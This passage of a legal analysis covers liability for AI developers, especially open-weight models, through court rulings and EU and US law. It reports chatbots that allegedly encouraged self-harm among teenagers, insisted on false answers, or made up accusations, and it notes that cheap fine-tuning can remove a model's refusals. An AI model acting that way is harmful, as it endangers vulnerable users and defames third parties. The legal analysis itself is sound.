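Her first reason is harder to apply elsewhere, partly because lawyers disagree about its breadth. The law firm Benesch takes it to mean that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that a reasonable reader would treat the chatbot's statements as fact. According to Eric Goldman's blog, such suits have no future if disclaimers are enough. A narrower reading fits Cason's words better, because she described "a reasonable user like Riehl" and relied on what Riehl himself knew. If he had printed the accusation, his readers would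 have seen neither OpenAI's notices nor ChatGPT's remark about the link. Plaintiffs are still suing. In June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth American defamation claims over AI output.

A Chinese court also gave weight to a company's notices. In 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, summarises the ruling from the court's announcement of 29 December 2025, because the court had not published the judgment.

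The Hangzhou court classed generative AI as a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. Among other duties, the company had to tell users about the limits of its service. The court found that it had done so sufficiently by putting notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places in the interface. The company's defence also relied on the required national security filings, which it had completed, and on evidence that it used several layers of safeguards to make its answers more reliable.

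The companion-app company would face a stricter standard in Hangzhou. According to CTILS, the court expects a provider to warn users conspicuously and at an appropriate moment when a professional query involves personal safety. Services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must also meet higher technical requirements. A general notice that answers may be wrong would meet neither requirement. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers add that this user suffered no actual harm, and they leave open what a company owes a vulnerable user who is harmed.

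### German orders against the company that presents the answer

German courts have been less willing to accept that people discount what an AI system says. On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning group that denies receiving any state money. In September, Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI not to repeat the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

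The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, because xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on its account. The judges also refused to assume that users of X don't take Grok's posts as factual claims. Grok had described its statements as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight. Unlike in *Walters*, where the chatbot's remarks about its own limits had helped OpenAI, Grok's remarks about its reliability hurt xAI in the Hamburg case.

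LG Hamburg decided quickly, without an oral hearing, and xAI submitted nothing on whether the statement was true. Campact sought only an order to stop, which a claimant can get under German law without proving that the defendant was careless. A company's efforts to warn therefore matter less than they would in a claim for compensation.

LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ruled similarly on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, had associated two publishers with scams and subscription traps. Google labelled the summary as AI-generated, linked it to web pages, and offered more information behind a menu symbol. It argued that it was only displaying other people's information, but the court treated the summary as Google's own content and granted most of the publishers' requests. *German ruling declares Google liable for false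 answers in AI Overviews* (Bastian, 2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results. This order is also provisional (TCI Law, *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*), and Google had a month to appeal.

The same reasoning applies to companies that use a chatbot to serve their own customers. Aesthetify, a German company, denied responsibility after its chatbot made false claims about medical specialist titles. A court ruled against it in May 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*.

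With an open model, the deployer is normally the company that presents the answers. A developer that only publishes a file has no account or search page where it adopts the model's output as its own. These rulings may therefore give it some protection, though not because of anything on its model card. An order to stop would also have little effect, because the developer can't change what downloaded copies produce.

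### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most important American ruling on a death allegedly linked to a chatbot came two days after *Walters*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly to ones based on the television series *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

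In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Her order does not establish what the app did to Setzer or whether its warnings were good enough.

Lawyers give different accounts of whether Conway ruled that the Character.AI app is a product. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written for the defence side, reports that the question remained open. McWaters and Stubblefield's *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026) reports that Conway agreed the app was a product. The order better supports the second account, but with a limit. Conway wrote that Character.AI is a product "so far as" the claims arise from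 defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She treated the claims about missing age checks, missing ways to report problems and the chatbots' human mannerisms as claims about defects.

The line between design and expression is hard to apply to open weights, because a file of weights has no age check or reporting button to criticise. A plaintiff would have to complain about how the model talks, which is closer to "expressions". Still, Conway treated imitation of human mannerisms as a design choice, and developers can train a model to do this or not. The subscriber could argue that a habit of agreeing with hopeless statements is a design choice too. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

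The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's use of technology or routinely read software warnings. In Florida, a plaintiff who ignored a product's warning label cannot blame the injury on a poor warning. Judge Conway found no authority requiring a plaintiff to allege a history of heeding warnings. It was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. A plaintiff in an open-weights case could use that ruling to survive a motion to dismiss, but would later have to prove what someone would have done differently if the model card had given a better warning.

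Both sides can draw on Conway's treatment of duty. Under Florida law, a person who creates a foreseeable risk owes a duty only if they are "in a position to control the risk". A developer of open weights will argue that it gave up control when it published them. A plaintiff can reply that Conway traced the duty to the defendants' act of "releasing Character A.I. to the public", and that an open developer also controls its release. The weakness in that reply is that Character Technologies kept running its app after releasing it.

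Of these cases, the complaint against Google comes closest to the position of a model developer. Garcia alleged that Google invented and first built the underlying model and supplied the cloud computing that the app needed to exist. Conway held that these allegations were enough for a claim against Google as a component supplier. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, suggests that suppliers respond by building safeguards into their models or by requiring safety tests and content filters as a condition of integration. Such a condition goes well beyond the advice on most model cards.

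One passage in the order favours open developers. Conway wrote that Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology that Google had made public and that was similar to LaMDA, Google's earlier chat model. She compared this to a case in which makers of generic drugs had copied a brand-name company's label. A developer could argue that published weights are also public technology that others choose to use, but the comparison looks weak. According to the complaint, Google had refused to release LaMDA itself. The generic drug makers had also copied only a text, whereas a company that downloads weights puts the developer's finished work into its own product.

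Developers have a better argument against a claim that they aided and abetted a deployer's wrongdoing, which requires that they actually knew of the wrong and substantially helped with it. Conway let such a claim against Google proceed because Google had allegedly fitted its services to Character Technologies' needs. She contrasted *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for a terrorist group's use of a service that was open to everyone. A developer that offers the same file to everyone is more like Twitter than Google.

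No higher court reviewed the order. McWaters and Stubblefield note that Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties later settled.

### Terms of use and public reassurance

OpenAI relies more directly on its written terms in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI argued that he had misused the service. Its terms forbade minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbade anyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree not to treat the output as their only source of truth. It added that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Arnold & Porter reported in February 2026 that the court had not yet resolved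 duty, defect or causation.

These clauses are hard to enforce as contract terms against minors, who can usually cancel their agreements, as Garcia did on her son's behalf. As evidence of misuse, the clauses have the same weakness as a list of banned uses in a model licence, because they show that OpenAI foresaw the misuse. The repeated directions to seek help are a stronger point for OpenAI, because they reached the user during the conversations. Even Arnold & Porter, in advice to AI companies, warns that failure-to-warn claims often depend on how visible warnings are, when they appear and how often they are repeated, not just on whether they are in the terms of service.

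*Raine* is one of many such suits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The allegations are not yet proven, but they suggest a risk for open developers too. If a developer recommends its model for health work and then cautions against medical use, plaintiffs could argue that the promotion undid the warning.

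Plaintiffs are also using companies' candour about risks against them. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff cited research by Google employees on how people over-trust chatbots to argue that the danger was foreseeable. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) predicts that AI companies' lawyers will press for less candour as a result.

### Open weights

No reported decision appears to settle whether a developer must compensate a person shown in a sexual image that somebody made with a downloaded copy of its model. Courts have ruled in cases brought against companies that publish model weights, but on other subjects. *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), in California, concerned the use of books to train Meta's Llama models, and *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), in England, concerned copyright and trade marks. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists a suit over AI-generated images filed against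 xAI in January 2026, but xAI runs its image generator itself.

The closest ruling on derivative models is a Chinese copyright case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Users of an AI platform had made and shared small add-on models that produced recognisable Ultraman pictures. Hogan Lovells report that the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement because it had not taken reasonable care to prevent it. An appeal court agreed in December 2024. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a Shanghai court cleared another platform in November 2025, partly because its user agreement contained clauses protecting intellectual property. That platform also had a working complaints system, so its terms were not its only safeguard. Both platforms could still remove a model after a complaint, which makes them more like Hugging Face than like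 a developer whose weights others have already downloaded.

A dispute over Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, is more informative about warnings, although it never reached judgment. At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her and cited links that did not support it. Within days, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said it had never meant Gemma as a consumer tool and had seen non-developers asking it factual questions. Developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded the weights still had them. TechCrunch's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Blackburn accuses model of defamation* (2025) adds that the activist Robby Starbuck, who had sued Google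 that month, also complained of statements by Gemma.

Google's explanation is in effect a statement about who the model was intended for, and many model cards contain similar statements. It would be a poor defence where the developer had put the model on a public website, because members of the public were foreseeable users. It is a better defence where a deployer ignored the statement and built a fact-finding app. The statement would not help the person whom the model accused in either situation, because that person had no reason to read it.

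This is also the main difficulty in applying *Walters* or the Hangzhou ruling to published weights. The companies in those two cases controlled the screen where the answer appeared and could put a notice beside it, whereas the developer in the app case could give a warning only in its model card.

Even a notice in the right place might not have helped. A disclaimer defeated Walters's claim because it affected what Riehl believed, and a false accusation does little damage if nobody believes it. Other harms don't depend on belief in the same way. The neighbour is humiliated even if her colleagues know the images are fake. The subscriber may have known that chatbots make mistakes and still been influenced by one that agreed with every hopeless thought.

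Some of the warnings Riehl received in *Walters* were in ChatGPT's own replies, which included statements that it could not open the link and lacked information about the period. A developer that trains an open model to give such warnings could therefore cite the ruling, at least where nobody has retrained the model to omit them.

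## What European law says about warnings and open-source models

European law gives a developer's warnings less weight than American law does, at least in claims by people injured by defective products. The main rules are in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law and, with few exceptions, may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's.

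A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless, so a developer cannot win merely by showing that it wrote a careful model card.

### Weights as a product

Under Article 4, software is a product. Recital 13 adds that this holds whether people install the software or use it over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law, aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

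The law is less clear about a file of weights on its own. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software", and it mentions AI systems but not models. A developer could argue that weights are only data until someone loads them into a program. However, legislators covered software because it can cause damage "through its execution", and people download weights to run them. Article 4 also defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that someone integrates into a product, which seems to describe the weights inside a companion app.

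The new rules may also not cover Ergo because of their starting date. A manufacturer places a product on the market when it first supplies it in the EU, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, eight days before the cut-off. If that upload placed Ergo on the market, Ergo stays under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disagreed about whether those covered software at all. A claimant might answer that every download is a separate product, as every car is. Either way, an app that a company launches in January 2027 is a new product, even if it runs on Ergo.

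### What a warning can still do

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's labelling and instructions, so they can take a model card into account. But according to recital 31, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

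Comment l in the American products Restatement leads to a similar result, but only where the maker could reasonably have adopted a safer design, a condition Recital 31 does not include. A manufacturer may still escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although member states can remove that defence for some kinds of product. The defence does not depend on what the manufacturer itself knew, so a developer that never simulated long conversations with depressed users cannot rely on its ignorance if such a test would have exposed the problem.

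Developers will probably focus on the word "otherwise". If a model card describes a model as a tool for summarising contracts, the developer can say that nobody was entitled to expect it to handle a suicidal user well, so it was never defective. This argument is fair for a specialised model but much weaker for a general chat model whose developer knows that companies build companions on it. The public surely expects a companion chatbot not to encourage self-harm, regardless of what is in a model card that subscribers never see.

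European courts judge a product's safety by what the public at large is entitled to expect. In *Walters*, the journalist's own experience of ChatGPT's mistakes helped OpenAI, but a European court deciding whether a product is defective would not ask what one experienced user knew. The European standard may also suit bystanders better than the American test, based on users' expectations, under which the Oklahoma City claimants lost.

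Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a distracted machine operator or the predictable behaviour of children. Confiding in a companion chatbot every night is hardly misuse. Sexual harassment is harder to count as foreseeable use, because recital 46 describes such use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The image model's developer could argue that the harasser's conduct was predictable but not lawful. However, in an example from recital 55, the manufacturer remains fully liable when an outsider exploits a security weakness, even though the outsider may well be a criminal.

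### The harms covered and the end of "as is"

Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim, so a company can't recover its losses when a faulty model causes its product launch to fail. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses don't support a claim by themselves.

In European law, personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. This could make a large difference to the neighbour in the bystander case, whose claim might fail in America because of the kind of loss she suffered. In Europe, her anxiety could count as a personal injury if it were medically diagnosed, and compensation for an injury includes lost income. She would still have to show which model the harasser used, and national law would decide whether she recovers anything for her humiliation.

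Article 15 prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. American courts tend to reach the same result for bodily injury, but the European rule applies to every harm the directive covers. NVIDIA's "AS IS" clause would therefore not protect the company from an injured subscriber's claim, even if the subscriber had accepted the licence.

Companies can still use contracts to decide which of them finally bears the cost. A developer that compensates a subscriber can try to recover the money from the app company under national law, perhaps relying on an indemnity in its licence. Article 12 also expressly allows a company that integrates software from a small or very small enterprise to agree in advance not to pass such claims back to that enterprise, on the ground that injured people can always claim from the maker of the finished product.

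### When other companies build on the model or alter it

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce that liability. So if the chat model itself is defective, the developer can't reduce what it owes the subscriber by showing that the app company ignored its advice about the filter.

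The developer has a better defence under Article 11, which protects it from liability if the finished product was defective because of that product's design or the instructions the app company gave the developer. The outcome is close to all or nothing. Suppose the subscriber's damages come to €1 million. If the model encourages self-harm when run on its own, the developer may owe the full amount and have to seek a contribution from the app company. If only the app's system prompt produces that behaviour, the developer owes nothing. In an American state with several liability, a jury could reach a result between these two by assigning 25% of the fault to the developer.

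A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes a manufacturer itself. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment.
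- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals increases the risk, but a careful developer will have foreseen this in its risk assessment, so the modification may not count as substantial. The original developer would then have more trouble arguing that the altered model was a new product that only the party who fine-tuned it was responsible for. That party could still be liable if it supplies the model under its own name, since anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer counts as one.

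The definition of control matters even more for open-weight models. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which Article 4 defines to include modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Under recital 18, failing to prohibit something is not consent, but an open licence goes further by expressly permitting people to alter the model.

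Taken literally, this could make a developer liable for defects that strangers introduce in thousands of derivative models. A court would probably try to avoid that result, and might require that the developer consented to the particular change. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence would help NVIDIA here, because a user who removes a guardrail without replacing it loses the licence. The image model's developer could likewise say that it never consented to anyone removing its filter to harass someone. The neighbour would answer that the model was already defective when it was released, because the filter was so easy to delete.

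Article 4 also treats a manufacturer as keeping control of a product if it can supply updates. The developer of an open model can supply one by publishing a corrected version. Manufacturers have no general duty to provide updates, but one that could have supplied an update needed to keep the product safe may not be able to argue that the defect arose later. Under recital 51, a manufacturer is not responsible if it supplied a security update that the owner failed to install. Publishing a fix may therefore protect a developer more than adding a warning to the model card.

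### The open-source exemption

Under Article 2, the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". Uploading such software to a public repository does not in itself make it commercial. Charging for it does, and so does asking for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

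A university that publishes a research model under a permissive licence and earns nothing from it is probably exempt, because supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle not commercial. But the university would probably lose the exemption for that model if it began selling companies access to it, despite its non-profit status.

A company that gives away a model and also charges for hosted access to it has a much weaker case. The directive does not mention this arrangement, but recital 26 covers free products whose supply has a business character, such as those given away in a sponsoring campaign. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets security rules for digital products, offers a comparison. Prighter's *Recital 18* reproduces a passage from the Act under which open-source software is not commercial if its manufacturer does not monetise it. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies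 CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the European Commission counts paid enterprise editions and services monetised through the software as commercial.

That guidance does not bind a court in a product liability case. A developer could argue that the free download is separate from the paid service, and that people who run the model themselves pay the developer nothing. But a court that looked at the business as a whole would probably treat both the download and the service as commercial, as with Amazon's two ways of supplying Ergo.

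Recital 14 describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. A licence that bans sexual images of real people restricts how people may use the model. The image model's developer may therefore lose the exemption by banning the use that harmed the neighbour.

The loss may not matter much if the developer is not a business. Only commercial supply counts as placing a product on the market, and under Article 11 a manufacturer that never placed its product on the market is not liable. A university that released a model under a restrictive licence could still use that defence, but it would have to prove it. So whether the release was commercial will often matter more than the wording of the licence.

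Even a model with a permissive licence might not meet the description in recital 14. If a court decided that weights are not source code, few open-weight models would meet it, because developers rarely publish all the code with the weights.

Under recital 15, when a company builds a commercial product on an exempt model, an injured person can claim from that company but not from the model's maker. If a university had published the chat model, the app company would owe the subscriber the full €1 million, even if the fault lay entirely in how the university trained the model. If the app company had no money, the subscriber would recover nothing under the directive. The subscriber could still sue the university under national rules on carelessness, which the directive leaves in place, and the model card would again matter as evidence of reasonable care.

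### What the AI Act requires and excuses

The AI Act regulates how companies develop and supply AI, and authorities enforce it with fines. Under the Act, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A provider is the company that places such a model on the market under its own name.

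Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

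The duty to give other companies information about a model is the closest thing in European law to a compulsory model card, so it is striking that open models are exempt. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a provider qualifies for the exemption only if the licence meets certain conditions, the provider does not monetise the model, and it publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Publishing how to use a model is still less demanding than telling an app company where it fails.

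The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must meet the documentation duties and also assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they must notify the Commission and make their models safe and secure, even if the models are open-source.

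Someone who alters a model can become a provider too. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission expects this particularly when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the original training took 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^24. A fine-tuning run of 10^20 operations, one twenty-thousandth of the threshold, could remove the model's refusals. Whoever did this would probably not become a provider under the AI Act, but could be liable as a manufacturer under the product directive if they supplied the altered model commercially.

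Complying with the AI Act does not defeat a claim for damages. Under Article 11 of the product directive, a manufacturer escapes liability only if obeying the law made the product defective. No rule in the AI Act requires a developer to leave out a self-harm filter. But courts consider safety requirements when they decide how safe people may expect a product to be, so evidence of compliance may still help a developer.

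Breaching a safety requirement can hurt a developer's defence more than complying helps it. If a claimant shows that a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. It is unclear whether the AI Act's documentation duties count as such requirements. Even if they do, the developer of an open model exempt from those duties does not breach them by publishing a poor model card.

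The product directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order the developer to disclose its test results and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. Claimants do not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. These rules would help the subscriber more than the neighbour, who has no defendant to ask for documents until she knows which model the harasser used.

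### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned similar help for people who sue over carelessness. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Commission's September 2022 proposal would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would have left claims about defective products to the product directive. Its absence is most likely to affect people whom the product directive does not help, such as victims of discrimination or people injured by a non-commercial model.

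In February 2025, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew it that October. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee then voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

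Incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems reopened the argument in 2026. When Parliament debated global AI rules on 22 October, members split over liability. Socialists and Greens wanted new legislation, while the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The split did not entirely follow party lines, as Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal, called for an international inspection regime with liability requirements.

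*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the withdrawal and said the AI Act and the product directive already cover part of the problem. The Socialist member Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objected that its fines punish companies without compensating victims. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

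The comparison overlooks that the product directive will already treat much commercial software like a charger. Van Sparrentak's case for liability that covers testing and development is stronger. If an experimental agent breaks into a company's servers, nobody has yet placed a product on the market, and the company could not claim under the directive anyway. Those gaps have little to do with open weights. A new law would do more for people injured by open models if it made carelessness easier to prove against developers protected by the open-source exemption.

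When the Commission withdrew the proposal, it said it would assess whether a new one was warranted, according to *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), an account by Renew Europe, a liberal group in Parliament, of a seminar it held. At the seminar, the Slovak member Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová urged companies to test how their chatbots behave after weeks of conversation, when a child may have come to trust them. Such a test might also have exposed the fault in the companion app's model.

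National governments are implementing the product directive at different speeds. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A person generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive that their country hasn't implemented, though judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can. Until Austria implements it, a subscriber there may have to persuade a judge that a product liability statute from 1988 covers a chatbot.

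## What United States bills would change

The United States has no counterpart to the European product directive. Under state tort law, a judge or jury decides how much weight to give a developer's warnings, and legislators have proposed conflicting changes to that. Some bills would protect a developer from lawsuits if it published the required documents. The AI LEAD Act would make an adequate warning one of several duties. The newest proposals deal mostly with very powerful models and with software that acts on its own, and a model card would have little legal effect under them.

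None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so a member would have to introduce it again in the next Congress.

### Protection in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), it was the first stand-alone bill to combine conditional protection from liability with a requirement to disclose information about a model's training and specifications. A developer that published a model card would be protected from liability when licensed professionals used its system.

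The RISE Act resembles the learned intermediary rule, since a licensed professional can understand the documents and is responsible to the patient or client for the result. It could matter a good deal to a hospital that downloads an open model to flag drug interactions. The developer's best protection now is a contract in which the hospital promises to check every answer, but the developer of a downloaded model usually has no such contract. Under the bill, publishing the model card could replace that contract. The bill would not change the companion-app case, because nobody at the company acts as a licensed professional, and it would not change the neighbour's case either.

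A bill's effect would depend largely on what it required the card to contain. A drug company that relies on the learned intermediary rule needs an adequate warning. But if a statute protected anyone who published a card, a developer could earn the protection with disclaimers like those that Liang and colleagues found in most of the limitations sections of popular models. Fine-tuning is also a problem, because if the hospital retrains the model on its own records, the developer's card no longer describes the model that gave the bad answer.

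Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares this kind of bargain, the "carrot", with two alternatives. The carrot gives developers immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The "stick" is ordinary tort liability, and the "net" is a compensation scheme that pays injured people regardless of fault. Audits would improve on a bare duty to publish a card, because someone other than the developer would examine the model. Only the net seems to offer the neighbour much, since she can't identify the model her harasser used. The scheme would need funding, and a flat levy on developers would charge careful and careless ones the same.

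Dean Ball, who would give contracts a larger role in AI liability, has also proposed a certification scheme. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that chose to take part, which would protect those developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. For open weights, this looks better than protecting developers in return for publishing documents. A certifier could check whether the developer simulated long conversations, shipped a filter that was on by default, or released the model in stages. But people injured by misuse would lose their claim against the developer even if the certifier had missed something obvious, and certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient.

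A separate draft statute by Ball would set national rules for developers but keep states' general laws, including the common law, in force. Negligence is part of the common law, so the subscriber's suit would presumably survive. According to the draft's findings, a patchwork of state rules especially holds back start-ups and open-source communities.

State bills include versions of both ideas. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some bills would offer a safe harbour to companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, such as the framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. Bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere would instead treat an AI system as a defective product if it is unreasonably dangerous, has a harmful design flaw, or comes with inadequate warnings.

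### The AI LEAD Act

Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, with Missouri Republican Josh Hawley as cosponsor. The bill is with the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). Hawley argues that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child, and should be able to do the same with AI (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

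The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal right to sue and give an injured person four ways to win against a developer:

- The developer took too little care over the design.
- The developer took too little care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The developer made an express warranty, meaning a definite statement or promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it.
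- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Here the developer is liable however careful it was.

In each case the claimant must also prove that the failure or defect caused the harm.

A good model card is a defense only against the warning claim. The subscriber in the app case could concede that the warning was excellent and still sue over the missing default filter. To win that design claim, the subscriber would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, as many states already require, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

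The bill would also settle much of the argument between Sharkey and Ramakrishnan over whether a trained model has a design. It defines design to include the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. But the definition starts from the product's "intended or known" characteristics, so a developer could say that it neither intended nor knew of a tendency it never tested for.

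Under the bill, a warning is adequate if a reasonably prudent person would have given it and it has enough information for "an ordinary user" of the product. That user is hard to identify when the product is a file of weights. The model card in the app case might pass if the ordinary user is an engineer, but it fails if the ordinary user is a subscriber, because subscribers never see it. The bill excuses developers from warning about obvious risks, but it presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18.

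The warranty claim could make developers more careful about what they put in their model cards. Under the bill, "any material, positive statement" about a product counts as a warranty. For example, a developer might report that its model encouraged self-harm in only 4 of 2,000 simulated conversations when the linked filter was running. That is a useful warning, but it is also a statement of fact about the product, and an injured person's expert could rerun the test and find 40 such conversations. The risk is small for honest developers who describe their test conditions, but greater for a developer that promotes its model for health work.

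For the neighbour, the most important part of the bill may be its definition of harm, which includes reputational injury, financial injury and emotional distress. Under American negligence law, she often cannot recover damages for those losses. She would still have to show which model made the images.

### Altered models under the AI LEAD Act

The bill has a defence for developers whose products other people have altered, but it suits a company that sells a finished system better than one that publishes weights. A developer escapes strict liability for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. To count as substantial, a deployer's change must meet two conditions:

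- The developer had neither authorised the change nor reasonably anticipated it when the product left its control.
- The change alters the product's purpose, use, function or design from what the developer intended or tested.

Developers publish open weights partly so that other people can change them, and their licences usually permit this. Most fine-tuning would therefore fail the first condition, leaving the developer without this defence. The image model's developer could argue that it never authorised anyone to delete its filter, but including the filter and banning sexual images of real people suggests that it anticipated someone trying. Although the bill is meant to encourage foresight, a developer would have a stronger defence here if it had not foreseen the misuse.

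The app company left out the filter but did not modify the model. A deployer that does not substantially modify a product or intentionally misuse it contrary to its intended use can ask the court to dismiss it from the case, provided the developer is a party and can pay. Taken literally, this could let the app company leave the case while the developer, which had recommended the filter, remained in it.

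A court might avoid that outcome by treating the app as a separate AI system. The company designed and coded the app, so it would be the app's developer and be responsible for its design. The bill covers "any software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that meets its definition, which permits this reading.

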